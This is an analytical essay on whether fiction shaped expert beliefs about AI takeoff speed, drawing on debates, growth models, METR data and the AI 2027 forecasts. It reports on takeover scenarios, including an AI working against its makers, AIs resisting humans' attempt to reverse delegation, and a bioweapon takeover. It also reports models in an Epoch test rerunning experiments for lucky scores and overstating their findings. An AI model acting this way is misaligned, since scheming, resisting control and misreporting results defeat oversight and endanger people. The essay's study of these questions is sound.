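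The effect on attitudes was less reliable. One suggested reason is that opinions on science funding were already more settled, since it had received about 30 times as much news coverage as the other topic. If so, a story would probably have little effect on the attitudes of someone who had argued about takeoff for years. A risk can also feel closer without seeming more likely or faster.

People's estimates can change a lot without any fiction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on the audience at a Harvard talk about AI risk, which included a conversation with arguments on both sides. The median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. Those who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less. The audience had chosen to attend, and some people may have given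 the answer they thought was expected. Still, a 20-point change in one session suggests that something other than years of films can give people alarming expectations.

### Specialists and decades

Most of these participants were students or members of the public. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, ran the closest thing to an experiment on specialists. Field emailed 1,090 people and got answers from 111 with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Each read one randomly chosen passage:

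- a summary of the case for concern by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher
- an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies
- a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*
- a *Wired* article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk, which served as the baseline

Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field had drawn from AI researchers' objections in earlier interviews. Their answers moved slightly toward concern, but the change was not statistically significant, and the vivid scenario had about as little effect as the *Wired* article.

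Field's study leaves open whether stories influence specialists. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage if the groups were equal. With groups this small, a comparison between two passages would reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more. An effect the size of the one in *The As-If Machine*, where the AI-assisted scenarios beat an expert's vignette by a little over a third of a standard deviation, would reach significance less than one time in four. Field's passages were also nonfiction, and none of the nine statements was about takeoff speed. The closest, that human-level AI is too far away to worry about, concerns the time before takeoff.

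Some of the written comments fit the hypothesis that fiction pushes experts away from sudden scenarios. One participant dismissed a passage as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another, asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, named the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Participants found Russell's sober summary the most convincing of the passages. Two remarks from a group of 111 people prove very little, but they show that some specialists find a forecast less credible when it resembles a film.

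In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, Green (2004) had 152 undergraduates read a story about a gay man who attends a college fraternity reunion, and readers with relevant knowledge or experience were more absorbed in it. Someone who works in an AI laboratory might likewise be more absorbed in a novel set in one. But knowing what fraternities are like isn't the same as knowing how quickly software can improve, and a technical mistake that other readers would miss might spoil the story for an expert.

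The difference in time is harder to deal with than the difference in people. Someone who starts reading science fiction at 12 and publishes a forecast at 40 has had 28 years of stories, but also of arguments, colleagues and actual progress in AI. Suppose each story about a sudden takeover shortens that person's expected takeoff by 1%. If the effect is permanent, 200 stories would cut an expectation of ten years to about 16 months. If half of each effect wears off every month and the person reads one story a month, the total never exceeds about 2%. An experiment that measures beliefs once, right after people finish a story, would find the same 1% effect in both cases.

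## What the arguments for fast and slow takeoff rest on

Arguments are easier to examine than experts' memories of what they read long ago, because anyone can check an argument's premises. If experts got their belief in a hard takeoff from stories, the argument for it should include a step that only fiction supports. Its defenders mostly filled the gaps in the argument with comparisons to evolution, nuclear physics and computer hardware instead.

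### The debate of 2008

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky's central claim was that an AI that rewrote its own methods of thinking would get better at improving itself. Earlier processes lacked this feedback, since evolution built human brains without getting much better at evolving, and engineers built computers without redesigning their own brains. He expected an AI's self-improvement either to stall quickly or to accelerate rapidly, or "go FOOM". He thought a gradual takeoff was unlikely because it would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, a narrow range he called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

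A soft takeoff is possible under a wider range of conditions than this suggests. Perfectly steady exponential growth requires an exact balance, but a takeoff can be soft without growing that steadily. If the first doubling of capability takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes between about two-thirds and 1.15 times as long as the one before, a thousandfold gain takes between three and twenty years. The whole process could fit into a few months only if the first doubling were much quicker.

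Yudkowsky also appealed to evolution. Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees, by his figure, yet only humans have built a civilization. He took this as weak evidence that general intelligence has a threshold, beyond which a small improvement makes an enormous difference.

Yudkowsky also compared AI research to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each generation of neutrons was about 1.0006 times as large as the last, so ten thousand generations would multiply the number of neutrons by about 400. Had the ratio been 0.9994, the number would have shrunk by about the same factor. Von Neumann, Turing and Good had used similar comparisons, and all of them share a weakness, which is that nobody had shown that AI research behaves like a nuclear chain reaction.

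Hanson argued from economic history. By his rough figures, the human economy doubled every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every thousand years once they farmed, and every 15 years or so after industry arrived. If AI brought another speedup of similar size, the economy would double every few weeks or months. Hanson still doubted that one project could outgrow everyone else, because useful innovations tend to be numerous, small and easy to copy.

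He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team invented the mouse and set out to use its own tools to build better ones. The tools were excellent and other people adopted them, but Engelbart's laboratory didn't take over the computer industry.

Neither man needed a story to make his case, but both extrapolated from very little evidence. Hanson drew on three economic eras, and the other argument drew on the evolution of human intelligence, which happened only once.

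### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) expressed the question as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into a system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If a laboratory applies 100 units of effort a year and each unit of intelligence takes 20, intelligence rises by five units a year. If AI assistants double the effort but each further unit of intelligence requires twice as much, intelligence still rises by five units a year.

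Bostrom gets an intelligence explosion by assuming that the AI adds effort in proportion to its own intelligence, and that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making the system smarter, falls as intelligence rises. The philosopher David Thorstad explains in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that intelligence in this model first doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18.

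A simple version of the model reproduces these figures. Let I be the system's intelligence, starting at 1. Humans supply one unit of effort and the AI supplies I units. The constant k is set so that, in the first row of the table, humans working alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months. The other rows change only the assumption about recalcitrance.

| Recalcitrance as intelligence grows | Growth equation | First doubling | Thousandfold gain |
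| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls in inverse proportion | dI/dt = kI(1 + I) | 7.5 months | Just under 18 months |
| Stays the same | dI/dt = k(1 + I) | 10.5 months | About 13 years |
| Rises in proportion | dI/dt = k(1 + I)/I | 15 months | About 2,100 years |

The first doublings are fairly similar, so early progress would be a poor guide to which row was right. Almost everything depends on recalcitrance.

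Bostrom's main quantitative support for falling recalcitrance is Moore's law, the trend of transistor counts on a chip doubling about every two years. He asks readers to suppose that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he considers broadly in line with the history of hardware and software. The same effort would then produce larger and larger gains. Thorstad objects that the effort was far from constant. According to the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, keeping Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteenfold increase in research.

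Bostrom also gives five more specific reasons to expect low recalcitrance:

- Engineers could simplify and copy a computer emulation of a human brain.
- An AI could absorb far more material, such as the whole Library of Congress.
- It could run on more or better hardware.
- A single clever insight about software might be all that is missing.
- Once an AI's general reasoning was good enough, it could apply that reasoning to its own design.

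Thorstad finds the first three plausible but sees no reason to think they would lead to superintelligence, and regards the last two as restatements of the hope that an explosion will happen. Thorstad set out to cover every detailed suggestion in Bostrom's chapter on the subject, and none of them relies on a story. The single insight seems closest to fiction, since Thorstad's illustration of it, a lone programmer in a basement who starts and finishes the intelligence explosion, could be the opening of a film.

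### Whether ideas get harder to find

Thorstad argues that a claim as extraordinary as an intelligence explosion needs very strong evidence, and gives reasons to expect growth to slow. One is that researchers usually make the easiest discoveries first. For example, American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s.

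Bottlenecks are another reason to expect a slower takeoff. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the whole process is only ten times faster. Physical limits also constrain progress, because chips require energy and factories, and transistors must be larger than an atom.

These are good reasons to doubt that growth could continue forever, but they are weaker evidence about the first few years. Moore's law is the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Research rose eighteenfold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before. If the chips had been doing the research themselves, and their research capacity had doubled with each generation, each doubling would have taken a little over half as long as the last, producing an explosion.

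Whether research ability would keep pace with the chips is much less certain. Thorstad's remaining objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing have brought roughly linear gains in chess ratings, Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. The chess ratings support this objection less than they seem to, because the Elo scale is logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Different measures of the same progress can therefore support opposite conclusions, and nobody has established which best tracks the ability to do AI research.

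Forethought's work on what it calls a software intelligence explosion focuses on whether AI's research ability grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. Suppose that each doubling of AI capability doubles the amount of research AI can do, and that the first doubling takes a month. If each doubling needs 1.8 times as much research as the last, it takes 10% less time, and a thousandfold gain takes about six and a half months. If each doubling needs 2.4 times as much, it takes 20% more time, and the same gain takes about 26 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, and people living through either takeoff would find it alarmingly fast.

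In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought estimated that once AI fully automated AI research, there would be about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They put the chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one at about 20%. Their estimate depends on the size of the initial speedup, how quickly returns diminish and how far software is from its limits. All three are hard to know, but none is taken from fiction, and evidence could change our estimates of them.

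### Reasons to expect gradual progress

Christiano's argument is mainly about what comes before very powerful AI. If a company can build a remarkable system in a year, it or a competitor can usually build a slightly worse one a little sooner, and that one will already be worth a lot of money. He expected AI that could produce economic growth of perhaps 50% a year to exist years before AI that could produce 100%.

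Technology sometimes advances suddenly. The Wright brothers made rapid progress partly because so few people were working on flight. An atomic bomb doesn't work at all until many separate parts are in place. AI now attracts too much investment for a sudden jump to be explained by a lack of earlier effort, so a jump would probably require a threshold like the bomb's.

AI Impacts found none of the main arguments for expecting a sudden jump in AI progress convincing, though it considers the question open. It answers the argument from human evolution by saying that evolution wasn't selecting for science or engineering, so an engineer who set out to build those abilities might well have managed something like a worse human with a brain the size of a chimpanzee's. To the argument that intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm, it replies that people have invented many simple things, but large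 jumps in technology have been rare.

Some people expect a jump because a company could copy the first human-level AI onto vast numbers of computers. AI Impacts points out that all software can be copied this way. A new audio player can spread everywhere at once, but it replaces one that was nearly as good. Copying therefore makes an existing jump bigger but doesn't create one. This seems right, provided the earlier AI was nearly as good at the tasks that matter.

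In 2019, Tom Adamczewski, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a shift away from arguments that depend on a sudden jump in AI progress. In *Superintelligence*, such a jump explains how one AI could gain a decisive advantage and why people couldn't correct its goals by trial and error. Christiano and Katja Grace of AI Impacts stopped relying on a jump but still worried about AI's goals. Other writers focused on misuse, wars between great powers and competition that erodes human values.

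Christiano and AI Impacts explained their views on takeoff speed at length, which counts against the idea that fear of sounding like a film pushed them away from sudden scenarios. Experts influenced by that fear would probably soften their claims about speed without explaining why.

The shift in expert opinion may also have been smaller than Adamczewski's account suggests, because older writers often didn't distinguish speed from discontinuity. Good and Yudkowsky's feedback argument implies at most that progress would be very fast once AI could do everything human researchers do. Christiano agrees, and has said that most people working on AI safety do too. They disagree about whether AI's contribution to research might grow steadily before that point or arrive all at once. On this view, many experts lost confidence in a discontinuity but still expected a fast takeoff.

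### Citations and content analyses

Thorstad cites a little over seventy works in the text and notes, none of them published as a story, novel or film. By the same measure, Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a study of the assumptions behind predictions about AI, cites no fiction either. Both cite Vinge, but only his nonfiction. These are critical works, so their authors would have had good reason to point out a debt to novels if they had noticed one.

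*Superintelligence* opens with a fable about controlling a powerful helper, in which sparrows want to raise an owl. The book's AI takeover scenario comes two chapters after its argument about takeoff speed.

Fisher and Severini divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect human-level AI to transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They argue that the two camps disagree mainly about three questions that technical knowledge can't settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether innovation will outpace the obstacles to it. They trace the transformationalists' style of argument to Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and think that people who avoid the word "singularity" still argue this way.

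Bostrom rejects Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments about when human-level AI will arrive and relies on surveys of experts instead. Fisher and Severini suspect that many of those experts had already absorbed ideas about the singularity. A belief could pass this way from an essay by Vinge, a novelist, to researchers, then into a survey and finally into Bostrom's book, even though he rejects Vinge's arguments. Its origin could then be hard to see. But this path starts with Vinge's nonfiction, and it concerns when human-level AI will arrive more than how fast AI will advance afterward.

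Fisher and Severini also describe a much older precursor by the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the growth of coal output and later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Thorstad recounts that a 1960 model of population growth implied an infinite number of people by 2026. Neither prediction came true, but they show that people can project runaway growth from coal or census figures without drawing on stories about machines.

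Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the assumptions in academic papers on existential risk from AI. In September 2024 they searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science and found 233 records. They narrowed these to 81 papers by removing duplicates, screening abstracts and reading more closely. At least two of the three researchers read each of the 81.

They concluded that this literature often uses sudden, accelerating development as a "rhetorical device" to create urgency by suggesting that humanity has little time to act. They quote two papers that describe such a process but don't say how many of the 81 do. A claim that creates urgency can also be correct, so an author's use of suddenness is weak evidence of where the author got the idea.

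The choice of databases also limits the study. It excluded the blogs and most of the books in which people argued about takeoff, although Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that such publications dominate the debate. In their one summary of the Hanson–Yudkowsky exchange, they attribute to both men the view that advanced AI depends mainly on an unforeseen new idea, which is close to Yudkowsky's position but roughly the opposite of Hanson's. They write that fears about AI were once confined to science fiction, but they don't trace any paper's claims to a story.

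### The science-fiction charge

In a 2017 essay on mistakes in predicting AI, the roboticist Rodney Brooks made one of the best versions of the charge that sudden-takeover scenarios resemble fiction. He observed that in many Hollywood films the world is the same as today's except for one new thing. He argued that real superintelligence would arrive in a world that had already spent years adapting to less capable machines, some of them badly behaved. His objection is that the scenarios leave out this period of adaptation. It is close to Christiano's argument, and it doesn't depend on whether fiction shaped anyone's beliefs.

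Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, argued in a 2016 talk that people who can't immediately refute an argument can still reasonably distrust it because of who believes it and what else those people believe. He thought the beliefs in this case, taken together, looked a lot like a religion. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more political case in 2024, tracing the pursuit of human-level AI to a group of related ideologies. Bareis and colleagues list these as transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The Extropians hosted the 1998 discussion between Vinge and Hanson, so the social connection is real, though people can read the same things without sharing an ideology.

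Together, these criticisms suggest that a small, like-minded group found a dramatic picture of the future convincing and faced little outside scrutiny, so nobody made them fill in the details that films leave out. Bareis and colleagues provide some support for this, since almost none of their 81 papers discusses the chips, investment or politics on which AI depends. Films leave out these subjects because they are dull. The same omission in the papers is consistent with the criticisms but doesn't prove them, because philosophers also leave out such details when they are interested in a general possibility.

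The usual reply is that an idea's appearance in fiction is no evidence against it. *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of H. G. Wells, who described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. President Roosevelt would have made a serious mistake if he had dismissed Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard's 1939 warning because it sounded like Wells.

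The example is stronger than the website suggests. Szilard read Wells's novel in 1932, the year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, so fiction may have influenced a scientist who turned out to be right. But Wells was wrong about speed, because his bombs burned for days, while a real one explodes almost instantly.

By 1939, physicists had split uranium and measured the neutrons it released, so Roosevelt's advisers didn't need to settle where Szilard's idea came from. Similarly, resemblance to a film is not enough on its own to dismiss a hard takeoff. But this doesn't answer Brooks's question about what happened to the earlier machines.

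### Measuring AI's share of AI research

The nearest equivalent to those neutron measurements is evidence of how much AI research AI can do. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that models complete about half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) puts this at about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by May 2026.

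Through 2025, the length grew eight- to tenfold each year, doubling about every four months. That is extremely fast but fairly steady, and these figures alone don't show the shrinking doubling times of an intelligence explosion. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, so the evidence may soon become less clear.

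AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own research. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 standard workdays' work for every human workday. But people still chose the priorities and judged the results, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

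A follow-up in November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

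Researchers chose to hand over these tasks, and completing them isn't the same as having a good new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that comes closer to measuring whether models can have such ideas. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

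Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and they overstated their findings in their write-ups. Newer models that had probably memorized the paper did better but still fell short of it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they note that progress has been exceptionally fast. Their test covers only one technique.

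*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two further cases, in which agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. So agents seem much better at carrying out research than at deciding what research is worth doing or recognizing when it has failed.

The bottleneck rule that Thorstad uses to argue against an explosion shows why those remaining weaknesses matter. If AI did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go less than twice as fast. If AI did 90%, research could go at most ten times as fast, and at 99%, at most a hundred times. Fitting ten years of research into one month would require AI to do more than 99% of the work.

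Believers in a hard takeoff can use the same arithmetic to argue their case without relying on fiction. A laboratory could automate most of its research over several years and see only a moderate speedup, then accelerate sharply as AI took over the last few human tasks. Limited computing power might still hold the laboratory back, since OpenAI expects computing power to become more of a constraint as other bottlenecks disappear.

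## Stories written by forecasters

Some forecasters have written stories to convey views they already held, whereas critics of the hard takeoff say that experts absorbed their beliefs from stories. Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes a gradual loss of control. In 2022 the essayist Gwern Branwen published *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a short story about a hard takeoff. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, released in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario by a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Later that year, Yudkowsky and Soares devoted the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to a story about an AI called Sable.

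| Story | What its author already expected | Speed shown | Stated purpose | Evidence attached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *What failure looks like* | Gradual takeoff | Slow loss of control, then sudden breakdowns | A "more realistic picture" than the stereotype | Arguments, without dates or numbers |
| *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* | Large gains from bigger neural networks | Hard takeoff | To "stretch your imagination" | Links to machine learning papers |
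| *AI 2027* | Fast takeoff, probably within a few years | Nine months from automated coding to superintelligence | "Predictive accuracy" | Numerical forecasts with published code |
| The Sable story | Fast takeoff | Dangerous soon after training, then a takeover in stages | To make the danger concrete; it "isn't a prediction" | The rest of the book and its online notes |

In all four cases, the speed in the story fits what the author had already argued or forecast, as one would expect if stories illustrate beliefs that people already hold. Older fiction may still have helped to form those beliefs.

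Christiano rejects the "stereotyped image" of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. In the first half of his alternative, machine learning gets better at achieving whatever people can measure, at the expense of what they can't. In the second half, AI systems that try to expand their own influence come to dominate, which leads to sudden breakdowns. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he compared this to delegating the world's work to 100 billion employees. By the time humans wanted to reverse the delegation, nearly all the "people" doing anything would be AIs that didn't want them to. His story combines a soft takeoff with an ending that could look abrupt.

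Gwern's story begins, under the heading "1 Second", with a routine experiment at a company called MoogleBook. The story uses only effects already known from machine learning, and an annotated version links the technical details to research. The links can show that each of these effects existed in 2022, but a hard takeoff also requires them to combine into a sudden jump, which Gwern had to imagine.

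Sable needs abilities that didn't exist when the book came out. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context's notes for a video version, gives the example of reasoning in raw numerical vectors instead of words, and says such abilities could plausibly arrive within a few years. The plot includes a pandemic in several waves, so it must take months at least, even though Yudkowsky has complained about the long struggles in films.

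### How AI 2027 turns faster research into dates

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses each AI to help build the next. The scenario's central quantity is how much AI speeds up algorithmic research, measured as the number of weeks of work without AI that would equal one week with it.

| Date | What happens | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps researchers write code | 1.5 |
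| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most of the company's humans can no longer contribute usefully | 10 |
| August 2027 | AI surpasses the best humans at all AI research tasks | 25 |
| September 2027 | 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as humans | 50 |

Overall progress speeds up less than algorithmic progress. In June, algorithms improve ten times as fast as they would without AI, but overall progress is only about five times faster because computing power, the source of about half of normal progress, grows at its usual rate.

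China steals Agent-2 in February, which intensifies the race. In October a whistleblower reveals signs that Agent-4 is working against its makers, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending it does, and humans keep control. In the other, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 after a takeoff of less than a year, but the takeover takes more than two years because the AIs wait until 2030 to kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, explained in AXRP's *50* (2026) that the AIs are "not in a rush" because they first make sure they can survive without people.

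To estimate the length of the takeoff, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, assume that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027. They estimate how long humans alone would need to reach each later milestone without more computing power, and then how much AI would speed up the work. Their simulation raises the speedup gradually within each stage. A simplified version shows how this produces dates. If a stage requires H years of human research, and the speedup climbs from a to b by a constant percentage for each unit of progress, the stage takes

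H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a) years.

| Stage | Human research needed (median) | Speedup | Calendar time by this formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

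The three stages compress 118 years of human research into about ten months. In the model, ideas get harder to find, so each stage needs roughly five times as much research as the one before. The takeoff is still fast because the research speedup rises even more. If the speedup stayed fixed during each stage at the value it had when that stage began, the three stages would take about 23 months.

The forecasters were far less certain than the story's dates suggest. In their full simulation, the median date for superintelligence was April 2028, with an 80% range from June 2027 to after 2100. Their 80% range for how long the last stage would take with human research alone was 2.4 years to a million years.

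None of the numbers in this model comes from a film or novel. The initial speedup of 5, for instance, is based on the assumption that coding becomes about 100 times faster while researchers still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. The estimate of 25 relies mostly on surveys of AI researchers about hypothetical situations. But Kokotajlo and Lifland later added that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", and a critic could reasonably ask what shaped those intuitions.

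The March 2027 starting date is also uncertain. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) relies partly on extrapolating METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. In early 2025, the best model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. Lifland's median guess was that a superhuman coder would need to manage tasks that take a person ten years, on an extended version of the test. At 2,000 working hours a year, the task length would have to double about 16 times. That would take six years if each doubling took four and a half months, but three years if the first took that long and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. Lifland gave each pattern a 45% probability.

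The median forecasts for the arrival of a superhuman coder, adjusted for factors outside the models, were 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic, and 2033 for three outside forecasters combined. All of these dates are later than the story's, although 2027 was among the most likely individual years.

The supplements mostly explain a timetable the authors had already chosen. Lifland told AXRP that he wrote the first draft in early 2024, and that its timing roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when they started. Kokotajlo thought AIs mainly needed more training on long tasks. The detailed timeline and takeoff forecasts came later and affected the spacing of some milestones, but moving the whole story back a year or halving its speed would have taken too much rewriting.

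### Revisions in both directions

The forecasts changed several times after publication. In May 2025, Lifland's updated models made the median for a superhuman coder about two years later. Lifland and Jurkovic also acknowledged a coding error that had made one model's median about nine months too early. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the original models and predicted full automation of coding three to five years later. A major reason was a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated.

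Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Scores on a coding benchmark rose more slowly than they had predicted, while OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster. If progress continued at that pace, the takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

The forecasts shortened again in April, when the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the group judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It counted the section "China Wakes Up" as a miss because China did not appear to have merged its AI projects. It also changed its model to include the time needed to train a new AI after finding a better method, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

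The largest change came on November 10. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this below 4% even in their most aggressive model. All of these forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

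In these revisions, the authors moved away from 2027 when the data looked slow and back when it looked fast, which is evidence that they were not simply attached to their plot. The evidence is weaker than it would be from outsiders, because a group famous for a scenario set in 2027 has an obvious reason to notice signs that 2027 was right. In August the authors acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views when they chose parameters.

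### Attention and changed beliefs

*AI 2027* attracted attention, though people can read or recommend a scenario without changing their forecasts. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, recommended it while warning that "nobody has a crystal ball". US Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Lifland told AXRP that the response was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

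Lifland also thought that the scenario had made many readers more convinced that "it could happen quickly" and had brought people into AI safety work. He is more likely to hear from these readers than from people the scenario didn't affect. A better test would be to ask readers how long they expect takeoff to last, both before and after they read the scenario. Field's experiment was close to this, and its near-future scenario had little effect on specialists.

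Even readers who changed their minds may have done so about something other than takeoff speed. Lifland said the title contributed to people focusing more than the authors had anticipated on when human-level AI would arrive. A reader who moved that date from 2045 to 2030 might still expect the takeoff that follows to last ten years.

Some readers may also have trusted the scenario because of Kokotajlo's past accuracy, regardless of its storytelling. His 2021 piece "What 2026 Looks Like" anticipated chip export controls and training runs costing $100 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that OpenAI hired him a year later.

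The work also changed its authors' beliefs. Lifland had expected AI to become better than humans at nearly everything in the mid-2030s, but he moved his median to about 2031 after METR published its measurements and he worked on the timelines forecast. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, lists several ways he changed his mind in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. For example, he came to expect that AI hacking would matter to governments before AI-designed weapons did. He says the supplements turned the scenario from a "cool story" into a contribution to the debate.

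### Whether a story can stand in for evidence

Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares should have offered a theory that data could disprove instead of parables and the Sable story. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all jobs, has a stake in the dispute, but the complaint is reasonable. The Sable story gives no dates, so nothing that happens in the next two years could show it was wrong.

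Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer the story as proof. *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, says stories "can be compelling in ways that dry reason cannot" and warns readers not to fixate on one narrative. It notes that every choice in a scenario can seem plausible in isolation, which is how added detail makes an unlikely story feel likely.

*AI 2027* argues that vague claims are hard to criticize, whereas a concrete scenario lets people point to the step they reject and later check who was right. This has partly worked. Lifland credits Peter Johnson and the pseudonymous critic titotal with exposing problems in the timelines model, which he changed in response. *Comments on AI 2027* includes an objection that forecasters who list the gaps between a benchmark and real work tend to discover more gaps once AI has crossed the first ones. A reply concedes that people once made a similar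 mistake about chess.

Surprises are also hard to include in a concrete scenario, as Lifland explained on AXRP. If a startling event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome in any given month is that it won't happen, but the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%. A writer who always picks the most likely next step will therefore include too few startling events, but any particular one they add will probably be wrong.

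So far, the grading has mostly tested the scenario's predictions for the years before the takeoff, which largely extended existing trends. The more disputed claim, that 118 years of human research could fit into about a year, remains untested. The November estimate of a 1.7-fold acceleration is evidence about how the takeoff might begin, but not about whether the speedup can reach 250-fold.

Lawfare's review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book asks what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI, much the same question Rodney Brooks had raised. *AI 2027* answers it better than the other sudden scenarios do because it includes two years of weaker AIs, job losses, protests and government briefings before the takeoff. Officials in the scenario still underestimate how fast AI is advancing, partly because superintelligence "sounds like science fiction".

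## What surveyed experts expect

In surveys, the typical AI researcher has thought a hard takeoff possible but unlikely. That view has changed little since 2012, although researchers' estimates of when human-level AI will arrive have shifted by many years.

### Early polls

In 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. He asked when computers would show the intelligence of an adult human, and the most common answer was more than 50 years. He also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. According to his summary, quoted in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), about half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

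Nearly half of Michie's respondents took machine takeover seriously twelve years before *The Terminator* came out. Other fiction may still have influenced them, since they could have seen HAL 9000 or read *Colossus*. Michie's question had no time limit, so someone who expected a takeover in 2500 could have answered "substantial".

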